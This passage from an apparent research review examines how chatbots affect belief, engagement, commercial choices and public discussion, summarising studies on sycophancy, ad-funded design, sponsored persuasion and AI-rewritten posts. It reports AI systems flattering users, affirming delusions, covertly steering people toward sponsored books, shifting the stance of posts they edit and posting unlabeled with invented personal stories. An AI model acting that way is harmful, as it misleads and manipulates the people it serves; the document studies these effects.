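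### What decides the outcome

These experiments show what would happen if a company, government or other operator instructed a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories. Default chatbots aren't given such instructions, so the UK trials are a better guide to what a typical user experiences, at least for topics as widely discussed as climate change and immigration.

Chatbots are more likely to be wrong about topics with less coverage, and users are less likely to know enough to notice. A false claim that vaccines cause autism would contradict much of what a user has already heard, but a wrong registration deadline for one congressional district could easily go unnoticed. A chatbot with a low average error rate could therefore still seriously harm the few people who ask about less-covered topics.

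Whether an error leaves someone worse informed also depends on what the chatbot replaced. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Abu-Fadel reports that six chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%). On four search engines, the relevant first-page links offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The two definitions of failure differ, and Google objected that such queries are rare. Still, someone who switched from those search pages to a chatbot would probably have been better informed. A voter who switched from an official election website to a chatbot that gives wrong answers about voting 14% of the time would almost certainly be worse informed.

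In these trials, researchers chose what participants used instead of a chatbot, usually a search engine. Outside a study, the same people might have asked a friend, believed a post in their feed or not looked the matter up at all. None of the experiments measured what they would have done.

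## What do designs that seek engagement or advertising revenue do to users?

A company can easily measure whether a user returns to its chatbot the next day, but rarely whether the chatbot left her better informed. If the company keeps adjusting the chatbot to bring more people back, the effect on users depends on why they return. They may return because the answers are good, or because the chatbot agrees with them, which can make them more confident in their mistaken beliefs.

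### What engagement measures miss

Companies and researchers have several ways to measure engagement, and each measure can rise whether or not users benefit.

| Measure | Can rise because | Can also rise because |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | A hard problem needs a long conversation | The answers are padded |
| Return visits | Earlier answers were useful | The user now relies on the chatbot for decisions she used to make alone |
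| Ratings | The answer was right | The answer was flattering |
| Stated wish to use it again | The advice worked | The conversation was pleasant, whatever came of it |

Suppose Dana asks what share of her bus company's costs is covered by fares. One chatbot tells her 20% and links to the accounts, and she leaves after 30 seconds. Another asks for her guess, praises it and discusses it with her for ten minutes. The second chatbot is 20 times as engaging when measured by time spent, though she learned less from it.

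Users can't mark a chatbot down for a fault they don't notice, so ratings can miss sycophancy even though they seem closer to a judgement of quality than engagement is. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026).

Training on users' ratings can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic update it withdrew in 2025. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. These ratings tended to favour agreeable answers, and they weakened the existing rewards that had limited sycophancy.

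### Enjoyment and effort

Hall and Hart (2026) studied the conflict between enjoyment and thought. As Lee describes it, 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot's results resembled those of the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort.

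Hall and Hart did not test whether the extra effort led anyone to make a better decision, and some of the longer replies may have come from people defending themselves. The experiment also covered only one conversation on one kind of problem. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's preference for validation has made chatbots agreeable. OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that this can happen, but an experiment on finished chatbots can't show how they became agreeable.

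The quality of such advice matters because some people act on it. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of those said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

People don't always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. How a chatbot disagrees may also matter. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which chatbots challenged 1,035 Americans on their political positions. People whose chatbot also paraphrased their views and asked questions became less extreme and less hostile towards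 those who disagreed. A company would still need to know whether people return to such a chatbot.

Makers can fairly easily change how agreeable a chatbot is. Lee reports a test of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who had delusions. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed a delusion by 74%. Making a chatbot friendlier can have the opposite effect. Researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs, particularly when users disclosed that they were vulnerable (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026).

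In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) attribute chatbots' excessive validation to design choices that maximize engagement. The evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because training on ratings alone can also produce an agreeable chatbot.

### A month of daily use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics.

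The clearest randomized result is that people spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Design can evidently increase use, although some of the difference may be because listening to an answer takes longer than reading it.

The study's best-known findings, about heavy use, are correlations. At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialized less with other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and used it more compulsively. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's initial scores, but not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT as a result. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomize how much people use a chatbot.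 Even the heaviest use in this study was fairly light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28.

The comparisons of loneliness and dependence between voice and text are harder to interpret. Among people with the same daily use, those with a voice version were less lonely than text users by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point scale. They were also less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one, on a five-point scale. But the voices made people use ChatGPT for longer, so adjusting for time hides any harm they did by prolonging use. It also makes the groups less alike, because six minutes of daily use was typical with the engaging voice but only unusually keen users spent that long with the text version.

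The advantages of voice disappeared with longer use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text. Average loneliness and socializing fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

It is also unclear whether heavy users are addicted. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. People in those studies formed bonds that mattered to them, but the evidence was not enough to show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

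### Harmful conversations that users like

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that her value judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. The researchers could rarely see this directly in a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for it, by looking for conversations in which the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs or the user handed over her moral judgements or personal decisions.

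Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the chatbot validated what the user already believed more often than it invented false information, which was rare. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed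 conspirators because of it. Rates this low can still affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs at this rate.

These rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure a mild case rated as moderate counts as a success. Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05% of conversations, or about two-thirds of the reported total. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers could not count users who came to harm and never mentioned it to Claude.

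Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users who had adopted a distorted belief also gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgements, and showed signs that doing so had gone against their values. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations low ratings only once they have recognized the harm.

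People choose which conversations to rate, and the data can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Users might also rate relationship advice more favorably than help with broken code for unrelated reasons, but Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns across all topics.

A test of how such preferences affect training was somewhat more reassuring. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had a reward model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training with such a model might leave the problem about the same.

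### Who pays for the chatbot

ChatGPT now carries ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, business and education accounts, or accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. The ads appear below the answer. OpenAI selects them to fit the current conversation and, if the user has turned on personalization, other signals from their use of ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress and may then see a related ad.

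OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which ads do not influence answers. People on the Free plan can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to the same document. Claude has no ads, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

Advertising and subscriptions give a company different reasons to want more use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs the company 1 cent in computing. The company keeps $18 of a subscriber's $20 monthly fee if she sends 200 messages, but only $10 if she sends 1,000. If a free user sees ads worth 2 cents per message, the company makes $2 after computing costs when he sends 200 messages and $10 when he sends 1,000. It therefore gains from keeping him talking, as a social platform gains from keeping people scrolling, but earns less when the subscriber talks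 more, provided she would have renewed anyway. Advertising also brings in a sponsor with an interest in what the user buys.

### Sponsored recommendations

Sponsors can influence users more if they can affect the answer itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants used either a search engine or one of five leading models to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance.

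The researchers measured whether people noticed the promotion by asking them which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
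| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect in either format, but telling the chatbot to persuade people had a very large effect. ChatGPT's ads are closer to the placement conditions, because they appear below the answer and OpenAI says they don't influence it. If a company let sponsors influence the answers, the effect could resemble the 61.2% result.

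The persuasive chatbots rarely made up facts. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats when describing the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, but it suggests that checking an advertisement for false claims would miss much of the way chatbots steer people's choices.

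Labels didn't clearly help. People who saw them chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The study was designed to detect effects of about 10 points, so it could well have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single randomized experiment.

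An experiment on opinions suggests that a clearer warning can work. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK discussed an issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. Salvi and colleagues' warning was also fairly direct, since it told people that the chatbot would promote some products. The two results may differ because an argument about policy is easier to resist than a book recommendation. People can also overlook a label. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), about half of the participants asked about a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it.

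It is less clear whether the steering left people worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. They conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, but the test is too coarse to establish that, because it shows only whether a person valued the book at more than a dollar. It would miss a fall in value from $5 to $2. Most people in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

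When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search engine users but no more confident that their book suited them, so a company that tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that the chatbot served users better than the search engine did.

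The sponsored books were a random selection of those that matched the request, whereas real sponsors might promote worse or more expensive products. The stakes were also low, since steering someone towards a bad loan would do far more damage than steering them towards a different novel.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short instruction from the user eliminated the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. But people won't think to add such an instruction unless they suspect they are being steered, and only 22% of those who talked with Salvi and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

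### Do paying customers reward accuracy?

Subscriptions could give companies a strong reason to be accurate. Someone who pays for help with code will notice when the program crashes and can switch to a competitor. Users may also be put off by a slant they only partly notice, since people were less willing to recommend the stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% of respondents considered ads in answers unacceptable and 4% considered them acceptable, though the survey had only 48 participants.

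Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* argues that payment can have the opposite effect. If a user asks her paid assistant whether God exists, its maker has a commercial reason to have it give her the answer she wants. Customers may prefer to pay for a product that spares them the effort of engaging with unfamiliar views.

Which argument holds probably depends on whether customers can check the answer. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative may never find out whether the chatbot was right. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed fit this distinction, since users gave Claude lower ratings when they regretted what they had done but not when they had adopted a false belief. Those ratings came from a chatbot without ads, so advertising can't be the only cause of the problem. A company could test the argument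 by giving a random group of subscribers a less agreeable default for several months and counting how many cancel.

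## Does AI improve or harm discussion between people?

Chatbot studies usually measure one person after a private conversation. But people can also use AI in discussions with each other, where it may post comments, summarize a thread, rewrite a message before its author sends it, or propose wording that both sides could accept. Whether AI improves the discussion depends on the measure, because a discussion can get better in one respect and worse in another.

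### How researchers score a discussion

The best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 in *Measuring Political Deliberation* and illustrated with a debate in the British House of Commons. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle disagreements by giving and weighing reasons. Coders read each contribution and score what the speaker visibly does. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the index to online chat. The adapted version has seven parts: how fully people justify their demands, whether they appeal to the common good, respect for groups, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, attempts to build consensus, and general engagement. In a debate about free buses, "this is a stupid plan" would score nothing for justification, while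 "fares cover only a fifth of the costs, so the town would lose little" would score higher because it gives a reason.

Bächtiger and Lindell point out that deliberation research had not established what counts as a high or low score. The index is therefore better for comparing two discussions than for judging a single discussion. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) lists several newer measures, including AQuA, which combines 20 features of a comment, and separate indices for listening and for deliberative reasoning.

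Scoring discussions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models do it. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) also has models write the scoring rules, and treats agreement among several models as a sign that the rules are reliable. But models often disagree. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), three models scored the same 35 debates, all written by GPT-6-sol. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the other two models gave them 1.95 on average. Those two agreed fairly well about respect, but their agreement on justification was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

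*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that such scores measure how participants talk, not whether they reason together. A chatbot can easily write respectful, well-justified paragraphs that ignore everyone else's reasons.

Many researchers have measured rudeness with Perspective, a Google service that scores comments automatically. Perspective's definition of a toxic comment, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is a rude or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Later studies will need other tools, and their scores may not be comparable with Perspective's.

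Two further measures, the share of people whose comments get no reply and semantic similarity, need no judgement of quality. Semantic similarity estimates how wide a range of ideas a discussion covers. Software turns each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores every pair, from near 0 for unrelated comments to near 1 for comments that mean almost the same, and averages the scores. A lower average means a more varied discussion. Variety of ideas differs from the spread of opinion, which rose slightly after the default conversations in *DeliberationBench*, because people can hold the same position for very different reasons.

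A discussion can become more civil and less varied at the same time. In an invented example, three of Dana's neighbours comment on free buses, and an AI tool then rewrites their comments.

| As written | As rewritten |
|---|---|
| Only an idiot would tax villages that have no bus. | Free buses are a promising idea, but we should consider the cost. |
| Drivers are already quitting. Who will run the extra services? | Free buses could work well if the town plans carefully. |
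| I could finally get to my hospital appointments. | Free buses could benefit many residents, if the funding is secure. |

The share of rude comments has fallen from one in three to none. The average similarity between comments might rise from 0.2 to 0.7. No one mentions the villages, the drivers or the hospital any more, and it was the rude neighbour who had brought up the villages.

### AI agents as participants

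In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) put AI agents into discussions among 221 students at a US university. The students shared Thanksgiving memories in nine threads over four days in November 2026. Three threads had only human participants, three also had generic AI agents, and three also had agents with personas, each with an age, a gender and a writing style based on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one of the thread's four agents got a chance to respond. The consent form told all the students that AI might take part, but the agents' posts were not labeled as AI.

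| Outcome | No AI | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Felt heard (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Average similarity between human posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Thought someone in the thread was AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

Far fewer students went unanswered, mostly because the agents replied to about two-thirds of them. The students did not reply to each other more often. The share who posted a second time was almost the same with and without AI, so the agents did not keep noticeably more people in the discussion. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless argue that a quick reply keeps people in a discussion, since students who received one within five minutes usually posted again.

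Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their posts, which may be why students in those threads felt more heard. Agents with personas used the first person in 94% of their posts and often made up personal stories.

The greater variety of the human posts is the most interesting result but also the least certain. Comments in one thread influence each other, so the comparison effectively has a sample of three threads per condition. Even if every thread with generic AI had been more varied than every thread without AI, a split that clean, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. The students in the AI threads also digressed more, into films, games and other holidays. When variety is measured by semantic similarity, a digression raises the score just as a new idea does. This matters little in a chat about Thanksgiving, but it makes the measure less useful for a debate about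 a town's budget.

The AI agents' own writing is much more uniform than people's. Before the experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 120 real Reddit threads.

| Who wrote the comments | Average similarity | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 | 0.108 |
| Generic AI | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| AI with personas | 0.458 | 0.035 |
| AI agents on Moltbook | 0.321 | 0.013 |

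Threads on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write everything, are more varied than the simulated ones. This may be because Moltbook's agents run on many different models, although its threads also cover different subjects. Giving the simulated agents personas made their threads somewhat more varied. Choosing personas to represent neglected groups added no further variety, but it did change what the agents discussed. When four in five agents in the technology threads had female personas, the discussion focused more on usability, caregiving and unnoticed maintenance work.

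A few AI agents may therefore prompt people to say more varied things while adding little variety of their own. The effect on a whole forum would depend on how much of it AI writes. In the generic threads of the student experiment, AI agents wrote about a third of all comments, but the similarity scores cover only the comments written by people.

### Summaries and rewrites

On social media, AI more often works on posts that people have written. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, in which people saw AI summaries of threads in a simulated social network. Their comments improved, without a systematic rise in toxicity, and became closer in meaning to the summaries, but they engaged less with the threads.

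All three changes could have the same cause. Someone who has read a summary knows the main arguments and can respond to them, but has less reason to read or answer individual posts. If so, a point the summary leaves out may drop out of the discussion too. The form of the summary may also matter. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 144 people comparing written summaries with figures for how many commenters agreed or disagreed, and found that the figures amplified social influence.

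When AI rewrites a person's post, it can change what that person appears to believe. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve posts on 13 disputed topics, or draft them from people's arguments, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after. When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models behaved similarly. The researchers' summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), also reports that edits favoured gun control and feminism and pushed against the death penalty.

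More emphatic writing can't explain this pattern. It would have made supporters' posts more supportive and opponents' posts more opposed, and these shifts would have roughly cancelled out because the samples were balanced. Researchers also can't reliably predict the shift by asking a model for its opinion. For example, the models gave positive opinions of atheism but shifted posts against it when editing them.

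Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how such edits might spread. In their model, each person repeatedly revises her opinion:

new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts she reads

Here, *s* is her stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, *s* is 0.3, and a tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 100. The first posts express 55 instead of 50, and their readers move to 53.5. The tool then edits their next posts upwards to about 58. Opinions eventually settle at 59.5, a shift almost twice the tool's initial push of 5 points. In simulations on real social networks, with 60% of users editing every post, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

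There is good evidence that language models alter the stance of posts, but only weak evidence that this changes public opinion. No people read the edited posts, and the model of public opinion assumes that users accept every edit and that readers average what they see. When Velez and colleagues inserted slanted sentences into people's chatbot conversations for eight weeks, opinions barely changed.

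A platform can also introduce a slant through the instructions it gives its AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context, and tested it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When Grok explained posts supporting abortion rights, about 35% of its statements supported the post and 10% opposed it. When it explained posts opposing abortion rights, most of its statements supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers could no longer detect this imbalance after they removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

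### AI as mediator

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI system that collected written opinions from a small group, drafted a statement that the members might all endorse, and revised it after they criticized it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward.

Later work has extended this to longer discussions. *Beyond Moderation* tests "Dynamic Deliberation", which aims to keep online discussions from becoming superficial or repetitive. AI writes a new consensus statement after each round, and participants vote on it. *Beyond argumentation* has AI ask each person separately questions that prompt them to spell out the arguments for their view. It reports two experiments with 5,000 people in total. In the first, these questions moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation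 concerning mental health, compared with having AI correct people's grammar or having people write down their reflections.

People can reach moderate positions or agree on a statement without having a good discussion. A vague statement may win votes because it leaves out whatever people disagree about. Researchers could test whether a mediator helped participants understand each other by asking them afterwards to explain the strongest objection to the statement they endorsed.

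### Political practice partners

People who avoid political arguments with strangers may be willing to have one with a chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk briefly with GPT-4.1 about an issue each participant had chosen. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The table compares three of these four combinations with the fourth, in which the chatbot supported the participant's own party and agreed with them.

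| Chatbot's role | Affective polarization (points on a 100-point thermometer) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Willingness to have more such discussions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Affective polarization averaged 47.5 points at the start. The partner from the other party who agreed with people reduced it mainly by making them warmer towards that party. The dissenter from their own party reduced it mainly by making them cooler towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement. The effect of the predictable opponent disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance in the analysis. The researchers detected no change in people's own positions on the issue in any group.

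Trust in AI was lower after a conversation with the predictable opponent than after one with the agreeing ally, and the drop was nearly twice as large for the two partners who defied expectations. The benefit was brief, as almost all the differences had gone when 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later.

Discussion quality did not rise with satisfaction. Kim and colleagues measured quality by adding up seven features of each person's messages, including questions, thanks, toxicity, length and how closely they responded to the chatbot. Scores were highest with the opponent from the other party, even though people least wanted to meet that partner again. They wrote more and responded more closely to it, but used less positive language and thanked it less. When an index adds such features together, greater length can offset less friendly language, so an argument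 can score higher than a friendly chat. The score doesn't show whether anyone understood more. The toxicity scores were also imperfect, since most of the messages that Perspective flagged merely concerned sensitive subjects such as immigration and abortion.

The effect on polarization also depends on which side a person argues. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view, in two sessions 14 days apart. Most argued with a chatbot, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Among those who used a chatbot, people who defended their own view became less polarized straight afterwards, by 0.21 SD more than those who argued against it. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate would reduce polarization more.

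This is probably because the chatbot always took the opposite side, so people who defended their own view heard the case against it, while devil's advocates heard the case for what they already believed. Devil's advocates also reported understanding the other side 0.53 SD less after arguing with the chatbot than after writing an essay. They did better when the chatbot treated the exchange as a joint discussion rather than a debate.

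Overall, the chatbot was not reliably better than the essay at reducing polarization, but the study had so few essay writers that it could have failed to detect a real advantage. Among people who defended their own view, support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay group.

### Talk with other people afterwards

None of these practice conversations included another person, so their value for public discussion depends on whether people behave differently when they next talk to someone. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* tested this with 83 participants, who talked to a chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment and then discussed the same question with a research assistant who disagreed with them from a script. Participants expressed agreement with the research assistant in 49% of exchanges if their chatbot had reinforced their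 views, 39% if it had been balanced and 31% if it had opposed them. Open disagreement was about equally common in all three groups, at 11% to 14%.

A flattering chatbot might thus make people more agreeable for at least the next ten minutes. But the statistical test treated 502 exchanges as separate observations although they came from only 83 people, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. People may also have said "good point" out of politeness, or because they wanted to finish and the discussion could end only when both sides agreed. It is also unclear whether the agreeing or the opposing chatbot prepared people better. People who had talked to the opposing chatbot were more likely to have changed their position. When they praised it, they tended to mention the quality of its reasoning, while people whose chatbot had agreed with them more often mentioned friendliness.

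By contrast, a longer, three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their human interactions than those who used a neutral one. The study did not score any conversations, so nobody yet knows whether weeks of chatbot use change how people argue with each other.

### Political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. The data cover the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress. They conclude that ChatGPT made liberal authors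 more liberal and conservative authors more conservative, while hostility declined.

The estimated shifts are about 0.003 in each direction. Most comments score close to zero, and Wang and colleagues calculate that even a shift this small would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They also used software to detect AI-written comments and found that these tended to echo the stance of whatever they replied to.

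The polarization result may come from how the researchers classified authors as liberal or conservative. They used comments from June to November 2021, which include the "before" months of the comparison year. Authors who looked liberal in those months partly by chance would tend to look less liberal afterwards. The published estimates fit this explanation closely. Liberal authors moved 0.0029 towards the centre after November 2021, but only about 0.0001 after ChatGPT's release a year later. Nearly all of ChatGPT's estimated effect on liberals therefore comes from the shift in the comparison year, before its release, and the figures for conservatives are similar.

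Chance also has more effect on an average of only a few comments. The estimated effect was almost four times as large among occasional commenters as among frequent ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to occasional commenters' greater use of ChatGPT. Perhaps opinions on the forum drift towards the centre every winter and ChatGPT prevented this in 2022, but the sorting of authors is a simpler explanation.

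The fall in hostility doesn't have this problem, but AI may not have caused it. The fall was about three times as large among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of AI, as among occasional ones. The US midterm elections also took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the comparison year had no midterms, so people may have calmed down because the campaign was over.

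## What have experiments on ad-driven social platforms found?

Researchers have tested social platforms mainly by randomly assigning individual users to changes in what they see. They have paid people to leave a platform, changed how the feed algorithm orders posts, or changed which posts and accounts people come across. These experiments measure different effects. Showing Facebook posts in date order, for example, can't measure the effect of using Facebook, because everyone in the experiment is still using it.

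### Leaving the platform

The largest experiment on access took place before the 2020 US presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to do so for one week, so the comparison shows the effect of five extra weeks away.

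In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) report a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and compare it with earlier ones. The well-being figures for 2020 come from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*.

| Who left what | News knowledge | Polarization | Well-being |
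|---|---|---|---|
| US 2018, Facebook, a month | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina 2019, Facebook, about a week | Fell | Rose (towards other ethnic groups) | Rose |
| US 2020, Facebook, five extra weeks | −0.098 SD | −0.031 SD (affective, not significant) | +0.060 SD |
| US 2020, Instagram, five extra weeks | No detectable change in overall political knowledge | −0.030 SD (affective, not significant) | +0.041 SD |
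| France 2022, Facebook, about three weeks | −0.07 SD (political news) | No detectable change | +0.05 SD |

Arceneaux and colleagues pooled the Facebook experiments and found that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 SD and lowered political knowledge by 0.09 SD, while the effect on polarization was centred on zero. These effects are small. In the 2020 study, college graduates scored 0.54 SD higher on news knowledge than other people, so the drop in knowledge from leaving Facebook was less than a fifth of that gap.

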